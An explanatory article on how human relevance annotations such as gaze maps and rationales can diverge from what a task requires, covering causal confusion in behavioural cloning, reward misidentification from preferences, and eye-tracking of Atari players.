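# When human judgments of what matters disagree with what a task requires

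## Marked as relevant versus required by the task

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that pair an input with a right answer, such as a photograph with its label or a video game frame with the move an expert made. People can also tell the system which parts of the input matter. Some do this deliberately, by highlighting the words that justify a label (called a rationale), marking regions of an image, or listing features to ignore. Others do it without trying, while an eye tracker records where they look. All of these records are relevance annotations. Developers use them to influence what a model relies on, hoping it will learn from fewer examples or avoid accidental cues. This works only to the extent that the annotation agrees with what the task requires, and even a skilled person's careful annotation can disagree with it.

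In *Seaquest*, an Atari game used to train and test AI agents, the player steers a submarine, torpedoes sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* documentation, oxygen drains at a constant rate, and a player who does not surface in time loses the submarine. A gauge at the bottom of the screen shows how much oxygen is left. Players watch the enemies and seldom look at the gauge, since people tend to hold such long-term matters in memory, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. A developer who treated the gaze record as a list of what matters would leave the gauge out, and a model that could not use the gauge would keep losing submarines because it ran out of oxygen.

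### What makes a feature required

A feature is any piece of information in the input that a model could use, such as the position of an enemy or the level of the gauge. Choose a measure of performance, fix the conditions of use, and let V(S) be the best score that anything could achieve using only the features in the set S. Feature i is required, given S, if

V(S) > V(S without i).

In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) call a feature strongly relevant if it is indispensable, meaning that removing it lowers the best achievable score. In *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) measure the importance of feature i by the size of this drop, V(S) minus V(S without i). Here V(S) is the best score over practically all possible prediction rules that use the features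 in S, so the drop describes the task and its data rather than any one model. Williamson and colleagues note that how large a drop must be to matter depends on context.

The numbers below are invented, to show the definition at work on the submarine game.

| Features available | Best average score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Enemy position, oxygen gauge, sky colour | 10,000 |
| Oxygen gauge, sky colour | 500 |
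| Enemy position, sky colour | 4,000 |
| Enemy position, oxygen gauge | 10,000 |

Taking away enemy position costs 9,500 points and taking away the gauge costs 6,000, so both are required. Taking away the sky costs nothing.

If a second copy of the gauge is added at the top of the screen, the best score with everything available is still 10,000. Removing either gauge alone doesn't change that score, because the other works as well, so neither is required. Removing both lowers it to 4,000. A developer who tests features one at a time, then deletes every feature whose removal didn't lower the score, will delete both gauges. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) calls such features weakly relevant, meaning that they can contribute, but only when their substitutes are missing. Testing groups of features together would show that the two gauges can't both be deleted, and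 the definition already allows such tests.

Images usually contain redundant information. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) describes photographs in which several distinct sets of regions each lead an image classifier to the same confident answer. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), Das, Agrawal and colleagues had people sharpen the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer a question. They concluded that defining the necessary region pixel by pixel is an ill-posed problem. People can probably still answer if some random pixels are blacked out. So "feature" should mean something like "the oxygen level" rather than "the pixel at row 170".

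Whether a task requires a feature also depends on what other information is available, including information that isn't on the screen. Since the oxygen drains at a constant rate, a player that counted the frames since its last refill could work out the level without the gauge. A model that receives only one frame at a time can't keep that count, so it needs the gauge.

Whether a task requires a feature can depend on how performance is measured. If the measure is the score over the first few seconds after a refill, a *Seaquest* agent does not need the oxygen gauge. In classification, a feature that moves the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.9 never alters the best yes-or-no guess, so it is required if the measure rewards well-judged probabilities but not if the measure is accuracy. Judging a single moment instead of a whole game can also change the answer. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) shows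 a *Seaquest* agent whose attention falls on the gauge only in the frames where oxygen is running out. Something has to read the gauge to identify those frames, so it may matter in other frames too.

The conditions of use are the easiest part of the definition to overlook. Suppose, in another invented example, that the training version of the game tinted the sky redder as the oxygen ran down, and that the released version did not. In training, enemy position and sky colour together would allow 10,000 points, and the gauge would look unnecessary. After release, the same two features would allow only 4,000. A difference between training and use conditions is called a distribution shift. The tint is a spurious feature because it predicts the right answer in the training data but not when conditions change. Kohavi and John give a cruder example, in which a patient's social security number identifies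 the correct diagnosis for every patient on file but is useless for a new patient. V has to refer to the cases the model will meet in use, and training data can only provide an estimate of it.

### Where marks and requirements part

Set the annotation beside the requirement and each feature falls into one of four cells.

| | Required | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | Agreement: enemy position | False inclusion: the sky, if the player keeps glancing at it |
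| Unmarked | Omission: the oxygen gauge | Agreement: the sky, if the player ignores it |

Omission and false inclusion both occur in practice. When Das and colleagues asked how many players were visible in a blurred picture of three, an annotator might sharpen the region with two of them and answer "two", omitting the third. In a case of false inclusion, *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (2016) found that drivers often look at buildings and trees, though these hold little information useful for driving.

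The cell-by-cell reading is awkward when features are redundant. If a player marks one of two identical gauges, it would be unreasonable to call the mark an error, even though neither gauge is required by itself. A better test for a whole annotation is whether V(marked features) reaches V(all features). Marking the enemies and either gauge passes this test, but marking only the enemies fails because it gives 4,000, compared with 10,000 for all features.

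If a developer restricts a model to the marked features, omitting a required feature lowers the best score the model could reach, and more data can't make up for it. Including an unneeded feature doesn't lower that limit because, as Kohavi and John note, extra features can never hurt the best possible rule. They can still hurt a real learner with limited data. On one artificial problem with three relevant features and three useless ones, the decision-tree program C4.5 had an error rate of 24.3% with all six and 11.1% with only the relevant three. If the unneeded feature is spurious, the harm may stay hidden until conditions change.

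### Looking, saying, acting and needing

Much of the confusion about relevance annotations comes from conflating what a person looks at, what they say mattered, what caused their action, and what the task requires.

Eye trackers record overt attention, which is where the eyes point. Covert attention is the processing of something the eyes do not point at, including items held in memory. The two can differ for good reasons. *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task* (Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2014) modelled drivers who had to follow a car and hold a set speed at once. In the model, the driver looks at whichever sub-task combines high priority with high uncertainty and relies on memory for the others. Removing uncertainty from the model increased the divergence between its predictions of how long people looked at each thing and the human data from 1.60 to 4.43. An oxygen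 level that falls at a constant rate is important but hardly uncertain, so on this account it should attract few looks.

Guo and colleagues treat a look as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something is important. Calling it sufficient seems too generous, since drivers also look at trees. People also don't always take in what they look at. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

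Asking people what matters is a different measurement with its own errors. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people have more access to the causes of their choices than psychologists long believed. Participants chose between homes or films described by nine attributes, and the weights they reported correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average for homes and 0.57 for films. The results were less favorable in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, where in 18% of the tasks the weights parents stated would have picked a different school from the weights their choices revealed. Both studies gave people a short list of named attributes and time to think, so the figures probably overstate how well people can report what matters in fast visual work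 such as dodging sharks.

To learn what caused an action, one has to intervene by setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing what changes. If we change the gauge to empty on an otherwise identical screen and the player now surfaces, the gauge was a cause. The distinction between intervening and observing matters most in behavioural cloning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to predict an expert's recorded action from what was observable at that moment. The recordings show what accompanied the action, and a cloned policy can come to rely on a feature that did not cause it. This error is called causal confusion, and an example is a driving policy that learns to brake because the brake light on the dashboard is lit.

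Even the true causes of an expert's actions can differ from what the task requires. *Seaquest* gives a bonus for oxygen left in the tank on surfacing. A player who doesn't know about the bonus won't let the oxygen gauge affect when they surface, even though the best achievable score depends on it. Conversely, a player may surface out of habit whenever a certain shark appears, though the game doesn't reward doing so.

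### A mark gives a place, not a reading

Even accurate gaze data also leaves out what a person saw at each place they looked. Researchers usually blur the recorded gaze points into a gaze map, an image-sized map of where the person looked. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) treats this map as a probability distribution over positions in the image. A driver who stares at a red traffic light and one who stares at a green light can therefore produce identical gaze maps, even though only the first should stop.

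Highlighting a region, such as the traffic light, also only narrows down where the useful information is. The model still has to learn from the labels or actions that the colour matters and the shape of the housing does not. People have the same problem when they read maps of the pixels that mattered to a classifier. In the 2020 user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, participants who saw these maps talked more about legs and tails, and less about colour and background, than participants who saw none.

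### Turning marks into constraints

Before developers can require a model to follow an annotation, they need an estimate of what the model is using. They usually get this from a saliency map, which scores how strongly each part of an input affects the model's output. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the classic method, which computes how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted class. Guo and colleagues instead blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the agent's internal representation changes.

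Either way, the map describes one trained model. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) distinguish this extrinsic importance, a feature's importance to a fitted model, from intrinsic importance, its importance to the best possible rule for the data. They prove that the two converge when the fitted models, with and without the feature, approach the best possible ones fast enough. The two can differ greatly when a model has learned badly, so a blank patch over the gauge on a saliency map may only mean that the agent has not yet learned to read the gauge.

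Developers can impose an annotation on a model by adding a penalty during training, and different penalties discourage different things. An exclusion constraint penalises the use of features designated irrelevant. A coverage constraint penalises neglect of the marked features but allows the model to use others. A matching constraint penalises any difference between the model's attention and the human's. Suppose the annotation marks the enemies and omits the gauge. A coverage constraint pushes the model to attend to the enemies but leaves it free to learn to use the gauge. A matching constraint pushes the model away from the gauge, as does an exclusion constraint if the developer treats unmarked features as irrelevant.

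Coverage and matching are harder to separate in the mathematics than in the definitions. Guo and colleagues compare agents with people using two measures. Correlation penalises an agent equally for missing what people looked at and for attending to what they didn't. They chose the other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because it should penalise only the misses. With Q the human map and P the agent's, each summing to one, the divergence is roughly the sum of Q × log(Q/P) over all positions. Suppose the human map is entirely on one enemy. An agent that ignores the enemy scores about 36, the maximum set by a small constant in their formula. An agent that splits its attention evenly between the enemy and a gauge scores log 2, about 0.7. This penalty is much smaller but not zero, because in a map that sums to one, any weight on the gauge reduces the weight on the enemy. A true coverage constraint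 would need a measure without that fixed total, or a threshold above which the enemy counts as covered.

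## Finding out what a task requires: causal confusion in imitation learning

To check an annotation against a task, a developer needs a way to find the required features without relying on the annotation. One way is to train one model with a disputed feature and another without it, then compare how well they predict the right answers in held-out recordings. In behavioural cloning, this comparison can favour a feature that makes the policy worse at the task. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained policies that predicted the expert's actions well with an extra feature but did the task worse because of it.

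### A light that comes on with the brakes

The main example in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" is a pair of driving policies cloned from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both policies predict the recorded actions well, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. If a pedestrian steps out, the car isn't braking yet, so the light is off and the policy doesn't brake.

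The light predicts braking because drivers hold the brake down for many frames. In the middle of a stop, the light is on because the driver was braking a moment ago, and whatever made the driver brake is usually still there. De Haan and colleagues draw this as a graph in which the previous observation and action influence everything in the current observation, including the light and the pedestrian. Of these two, only the pedestrian influences the current action. Statisticians would call the previous observation and action a confounder, a common cause that makes the light and the braking occur together even though the light has no effect on the driver.

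Held-out recordings don't expose the mistake, because the expert was driving in those too. The correlation no longer holds once the policy drives, because the light then depends on the policy's own last action. The policy itself causes this distribution shift, so the light is a spurious feature even if the car and roads stay the same.

An intervention would expose the confusion, because if someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would not brake. In the notation of causal inference, P(brake | light on) is high, while P(brake | do(light on)), the probability after someone sets the light, is no higher than usual. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that matches the expert's response to every such intervention has identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

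Statistical analysis of the recordings can't always replace the intervention. Standard algorithms for finding causes in passive data would keep a feature only if it adds information about the expert's action beyond what the previous observation and action already give. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple control problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. Two features that caused the expert's action carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about it, and the previous action, which was not a cause, carried 0.654. After they accounted for the past, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have discarded all three. This happens because the simulation is deterministic, so the present adds no information once the past is known.

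### Better predictions, worse performance

The main experiments used MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. In the confounded version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, which the researchers printed on the screen as a number in the Atari games. In the original version, they left the Atari screen unchanged, and for MountainCar and Hopper they replaced the previous action with random noise. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations. The demonstrations came from expert policies trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward by trial and error.

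In the original versions, the cloned policies approached the expert's score as they received more demonstrations. With the previous action shown as a number on the screen, they needed many more demonstrations or never reached that score. Yet every policy had almost no error on held-out recordings. In *Pong*, the confounded policy had the lower error on those recordings but earned less reward. A developer who compared the policies only on held-out recordings would have concluded that the number was useful.

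De Haan and colleagues also reproduce a driving result from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang, Devin and colleagues used 2.5 million frames to train two policies to imitate the navigation system of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, only one of which received the car's past positions. Wang's group tested both policies at eight new locations, and the game's own AI took over whenever a car got stuck.

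| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far before it needed an intervention. (Wang and colleagues use "perplexity" for a negative log likelihood, which can fall below 1, the usual minimum for perplexity.) De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. That seems slightly too strong, because the spreads for interventions and collisions overlap, and a car's past positions contain much more information than its previous action. The *Pong* experiment is better evidence about the cause, because the number on the screen was the only difference.

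### Searching over masks

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they train a single policy that can work with any subset of the features. A mask G has a one or a zero for each of the n features, and a zero hides the feature. For each training example, they draw a random mask, multiply the features by it, and give the network both the masked features and the mask. The network learns to predict the expert's action from the features that are left. There are 2ⁿ possible masks, so one network replaces 2ⁿ separately trained policies.

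The second stage can search for the best mask in two ways. To search by reward, the program draws a mask, plays a whole episode with it and records the total reward. After each episode, it fits a linear regression of reward on the masks used so far, which gives each feature a weight. It then draws the next mask with probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the list of weights and G is the mask, so masks more often include features associated with high rewards. At the end, it returns the most probable mask.

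This search handles redundant features better than removing features one at a time does. On the invented *Seaquest* screen with two identical oxygen gauges, either gauge raised the best score from 4,000 to 10,000. If the enemies stay visible and the search tries all four combinations of gauges equally often, the average score is 10,000 with the first gauge and 7,000 without it. The regression therefore gives that gauge a weight of 3,000. It gives the other gauge the same weight, and the search keeps both.

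To search by expert query, the program first runs the policy with random masks to collect situations, then picks those where the policy's action varies most with the mask. It asks the expert for the right action in each one and scores the masks by how well they predict the expert's answers. A pedestrian in the road with the brake light off would be a useful situation to ask about, because a policy that relies on the light would act differently from one that relies on the pedestrian.

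On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward came close to the original version's score after tens of episodes, and its masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. Querying the expert closed part of the gap and took fewer queries than DAgger, a widely used method that asks the expert to label the situations a policy gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

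Hiding single pixels would be pointless in the Atari games, so De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would describe one thing, such as the height of a paddle. The compression reduced performance somewhat. In *Pong* and *UpNDown*, the search by reward did as well as an unconfounded policy that used the same compressed screens. In *Enduro* it fell short of that policy but recovered part of the loss. Expert queries didn't help in any of the three games.

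The method depends on that separation of features. When the researchers mixed the three numbers describing the MountainCar state, so that each contained some of the previous action, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the search by reward and from −140 to −165 for expert queries. Thirty features allow more than a billion masks, so the search assigns each feature its own weight instead of testing every combination. That shortcut can undervalue a feature that helps only alongside another. The search also needs either an expert who will answer questions or an environment where bad policies can run safely, such as a simulator rather than a public road.

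### What the expert uses and what the task needs

The expert's answers show what causes the expert's actions, while episode rewards show what helps a cloned policy do the task. De Haan and colleagues attribute the Atari failure to this difference, because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. A *Pong* policy could agree with the expert on nearly every frame while the ball crosses the screen and still miss the ball when it arrives.

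Neither search measures V(S), the best achievable score. These cases, all invented except the brake light, show how the answers can come apart.

| Feature | Causes the expert's action? | Helps a cloned policy? | Required by the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard brake light | No | No | No |
| Sky colour, if the player surfaces at red skies out of habit | Yes | No, if needless trips cost points | No |
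| Oxygen gauge, if the player counts the seconds instead | No | Yes | Yes, for a learner without memory |
| Oxygen gauge, for a bonus the player doesn't know about | No | Hardly | Yes |

A player who counts seconds would ignore a change to the gauge, so expert queries would rule out the gauge. But the gauge and the count move together, both in the recordings and in later games. A cloned policy that sees one frame at a time can therefore use the gauge to learn when to surface, and the search by reward would keep the gauge.

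Neither search works for the unknown bonus, because no demonstration shows how to use the gauge to earn it. A cloned policy therefore does about equally well with the gauge hidden or visible. Finding this kind of requirement takes a learner that can go beyond the demonstrations, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, once with the gauge and once without it. Relevance annotations that match the causes of the expert's actions may therefore still be incomplete.

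### Copying the previous action

In many reported cases of causal confusion, the learner relies on the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. In their example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert in every frame except the one where the driver starts to accelerate, but on the road it never sets off. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from past observations.

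They also give a test for it that doesn't require knowing the right features. It measures how well a small network can predict a policy's next action from its last nine actions alone. On Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, so the clone's behaviour was much more repetitive. The same was true of all six simulated robots they tried. Some clones of a running robot never moved from their starting position.

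Dropping the history does not always solve the problem. Wen and colleagues hid the robots' velocities, which a policy could then recover only by comparing frames. In five of the six tasks, policies with two frames scored higher on average than policies with one. The running robot scored −38 with one frame and 820 with two, while the expert scored 1,336. The earlier frame contained both velocity, which the task required, and the previous action, which was spurious, so an annotator could not accurately mark the whole frame as relevant or irrelevant.

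Wen and colleagues trained the policy to remove information about the previous action from its internal features. A second network is trained to recover the previous action from those features and the current action, while the policy is trained to make it fail. Because the second network already receives the current action, hiding information that the two actions share doesn't help the policy. With a further penalty on the amount of information the policy passes along, the Hopper score rose from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Without that penalty it reached 683, even though the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times that of the ordinary clone. The mask search by de Haan and colleagues scored 145 on Hopper and couldn't run on the two robots with the most features. But Wen and colleagues had to specify which feature to suppress, and they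 found no significant improvement when the input was images.

A robot's own posture can mislead it in a similar way. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained policies to control simulated arms using noisy readings of an object's position. People steer the arm towards the object, so in their demonstrations the arm's position is a good clue to where the object is. The policies learned to rely on this clue and give the reading less weight, V/(V + s²), where s² is the variance of the noise in the reading and V is the variance of the error in the clue. In one task, with 12 mm of noise, they responded to the reading only 23% as strongly as policies trained without noise. When a policy moves the arm, though, the arm's position depends on the policy's own earlier estimates, so it is a much less informative clue. Under a constant error in the reading, all 15 policies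 that passed the study's checks made larger errors than their learned weights implied.

### More demonstrations or different ones

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that any of this is a causal problem. The supposed confounder in these experiments is the previous observation and action, and the learner can see both. Ordinary cloning would find the right policy if every relevant variable were visible, data were unlimited and the expert visited every situation. They think it fails because data are limited or the model is too simple, so the policy relies on a feature that predicts well and its mistakes then feed back into its own input. They show that if a policy errs in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, its total error over T steps can grow as T²ε, because each mistake can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated. If the expert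 labels those situations too, and mistakes are easy to recover from, the growth is closer to Tε. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, T²ε is 1,000, or an error at every step, while Tε is 1.

De Haan and colleagues' results partly support this, since some of their confounded policies did catch up with enough demonstrations. Later papers still describe the problem differently. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes causal confusion as something that happens without hidden variables, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden variable. In practice, the disagreement mostly affects the choice of remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, a developer should look for demonstrations in which the light does not match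 the need to brake. Ordinary driving provides few of these, so collecting more of it would mostly add demonstrations in which the two match.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, make demonstrations more informative by setting the expert's starting state at random. No action comes before the first step, so a feature that only displays the previous action is unrelated to the starting state. The method hides a feature unless some part of the state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions. It needs no reward and no further questions to the expert.

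Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings, the method almost surely never hides a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes that the expert isn't fooled by spurious features and reacts within a set number of steps. In a pole-balancing task, the method performed about as well as hiding the spurious feature by hand. In a task with a two-jointed arm, it did somewhat worse, probably because the compressed images didn't separate the features cleanly. The guarantee covers only features the expert uses, so the method may still hide a required feature that the expert ignores. Some researchers avoid searching and use the expert's gaze to steer the policy away from spurious features.

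### Rewards learned from human preferences

Developers can also ask people to compare two attempts at a task, fit a reward function to the answers, and then train a policy to maximise it. Under the usual model, the probability that a person prefers attempt B to attempt A is exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the total reward of an attempt. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the fitted reward relies on the wrong features. They used three simulated robot tasks and 52,326 comparisons, which they generated from the known true reward instead of collecting from people.

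| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward for this was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for reaching the target. As in *Pong*, accuracy on held-out data did not reveal the problem. Joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward in this task. The more of these features Tien and colleagues removed from the reward model's input, the better the robot performed, so an accurate list of features to ignore would have helped.

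Such a list would not have fixed the feeding task. A careful annotator would mark the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and the model already used that position, but incorrectly. In the training attempts the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. As a result, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

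Another version of the feeding task shows that the reward model and the policy can require different features. Tien and colleagues hid the food from both. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time, because it could learn to move the spoon correctly without seeing the food. When the reward model had to learn without seeing the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Success fell to 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could see everything relevant. An annotator asked whether the food matters would need to know whether the question is about the reward model or the policy.

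### Experts who see more than the learner

All these remedies assume that the learner's input contains what it needs, but the expert often has more information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a human driver who hears a car horn that a policy trained on video does not. Spencer and colleagues accept that such cases involve a real confounder, which unlimited data won't remove. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation is still possible. The test uses the demonstrations and a diagram of what causes what, including the variables the learner can't see. When the test is not met, the numbers in the demonstrations sometimes still make imitation possible.

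In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) applied this approach to robots navigating simulated mazes. In one task, the expert could see which way a four-legged robot was facing, while the learner had only a compass that a hidden wind disturbed. The wind also pushed the robot, so the compass reading predicted the expert's turns as long as the wind kept its usual pattern. Four ordinary imitation methods used the compass and never reached the goal after the wind changed. Versions that ignored the compass reached the goal in 74% to 91% of attempts in the medium maze, compared with 88% for the expert. The results for a humanoid robot in a large maze were much weaker, with success rates too close to tell apart: 8% for the best version, 5% for ordinary cloning and 7% for the expert.

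Before the wind changed, the versions with and without the compass scored about the same, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in a simulated recommendation task, where imitation was optimal as long as the distribution of the hidden context stayed the same, and got worse as it shifted. Tagor and colleagues could exclude the compass because they already had the causal diagram. In a real application, a person would usually have to supply that diagram, which would be another human judgment of what matters and could omit relevant factors or include irrelevant ones.

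With real robots, it is sometimes easier to change how people demonstrate. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view and trained policies to pick it up with the nearer hand. When the operators stood in the room and could see the block, the policy chose the correct arm in 50% of 30 trials, no better than guessing. Limiting the operators to the robot's view made little difference (53%), because they already knew where the block was. When the operators first had the robot lean over and look for the block, the policy chose correctly in every trial. Success at the whole task rose from 40% to 60%, though with only 30 trials per method, this smaller gain could be due to chance. Annotating the earlier recordings could not have helped the robot choose an arm, because the block was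 not in the robot's view when the operators made their choice.

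## What eye-tracking of game players records and what it misses

Gaze is one of the easiest relevance annotations to collect, because an eye tracker can record it while an expert demonstrates a task. Several studies of game-playing agents use the same recordings, described in *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). Four amateurs familiar with the games played 20 Atari titles for a total of 117 hours, mostly in 15-minute trials. The tracker sampled their gaze 1,000 times a second, with an average error at the end of a trial of 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or about half a centimetre on the screen. The recordings contain 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples.

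### Playing in slow motion

Atari games normally run at 60 frames a second. Zhang and colleagues paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames a second. They did this partly because people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. At full speed the game moves on by 15 to 18 frames in that time, so a recording pairs each action with a screen the player wasn't responding to. Full speed also leaves little time to look around. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one player was watching a red car 205 milliseconds before a pink car hit the chicken.

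At full speed, a player may not have time to look at something important. With pauses, players can look at everything they need before they act. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), which uses recordings made with pauses to train agents, gives this as a reason for their richer gaze signal. Even in these recordings, something the players didn't look at may still have mattered.

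But the players seem to have rarely used the pauses. Dividing 117 hours by 7.9 million frames gives about 53 milliseconds per frame, close to the 50 milliseconds a frame takes when a player holds down a key. In one simple scene from the game *Frostbite*, a player needed one look and 217 milliseconds to decide what to do. Most frames were therefore too short for a player to look around the screen, and the gaze recorded with a frame usually covers only part of one look. Reaction time still spans five or six frames at this speed, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their method when they write that it ensures a match between screens and actions.

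The slower pace seems to have helped people play well. The average *Seaquest* score was 52,774, compared with 20,182 and 42,055 in two earlier studies at full speed. Scores that high require surfacing for air many times, so these players must have kept track of their oxygen somehow.

### Comparing agents with people

Guo and colleagues used these recordings to ask whether agents trained by reinforcement learning come to rely on the same parts of the screen as people. They trained agents on six games with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. The agents often got into situations that the human players had avoided, so the recordings had no gaze data for many of the agents' screens. To fill this gap, the researchers trained a separate network to predict where a person would look. Its predicted gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on recordings it had not been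 trained on.

The blurring method that they used to find out what an agent relied on, called perturbation saliency, comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). It gives each position on the screen a score:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Here I is the original screen, Φ(I, i, j) is the same screen with a blur around position (i, j), and π is the list of numbers the network computes just before it chooses an action. If blurring an enemy changes two of those numbers by 2 and 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the enemy's score is ½ × (2² + 1²) = 2.5. If blurring the sky changes none of them, its score is zero. Guo and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and scaled the scores in each map to sum to one.

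They compared the agents' maps with the human maps on 100 screens per game, using correlation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Correlation is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations. Swapping the two maps doesn't change the correlation but can greatly change the KL divergence, as two invented cases show.

| Human map | Agent map | Correlation (higher is more alike) | KL divergence (lower is more alike) |
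|---|---|---|---|
| All on an enemy | Half on the enemy, half on the gauge | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Half on the enemy, half on the gauge | All on the enemy | 0.71 | 17.3 |

The agent in the top row attends to something extra, and the agent in the bottom row misses something. The correlation is the same for both agents, but the KL divergence is about 25 times larger for the one that misses something. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) likewise found that KL divergence was the most sensitive to misses of the measures it compared.

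The average correlation between agent and human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. Similarity also tracked the agents' scores during training, with an average correlation of 0.813 across five of the six games; the agents never scored in the sixth, *Montezuma's Revenge*. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each game contributed ten checkpoints from a period in which both score and similarity tended to rise, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. A comparison of 24 trained models per game from other algorithms avoids this problem. Its average correlation was lower, at 0.631, and ranged from 0.298 in *Frostbite*, which could be chance, to 0.927 in *Ms. Pac-Man*.

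Some of the similarity may also come from movement. In *Breakout*, *Freeway* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, but not in *Seaquest* or *Frostbite*, an agent's similarity to a simple motion detector tracked its score nearly as well as its similarity to human gaze did. The results suggest that people tend to look at things a successful agent also uses, but they provide less evidence about the things people don't look at.

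### The gauge and the lives counter

Guo and colleagues found the clearest omissions when they varied the discount factor, γ, which sets how much an agent values later rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for almost nothing when γ is 0.9, 37% at the usual setting of 0.99, and 99% at 0.9999.

The agents' maps most resembled human gaze when γ was 0.9. At higher values, the *Seaquest* agents also attended to the oxygen gauge. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent with γ = 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while the agent with γ = 0.9999 attended mainly to a patch at the top of the screen. Guo and colleagues identify this patch as the lives counter, though their appendix calls it the score. People rarely looked at either display.

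Of these omissions, only that of the oxygen gauge looks like an error, at least for a learner that sees one frame at a time. A *Breakout* player should keep the ball in play whether one life remains or three, so it's hard to see how reading the lives counter could raise the best achievable score. PPO agents also learn to estimate future reward, and knowing how many lives are left helps with that, which may be why the counter affects their networks.

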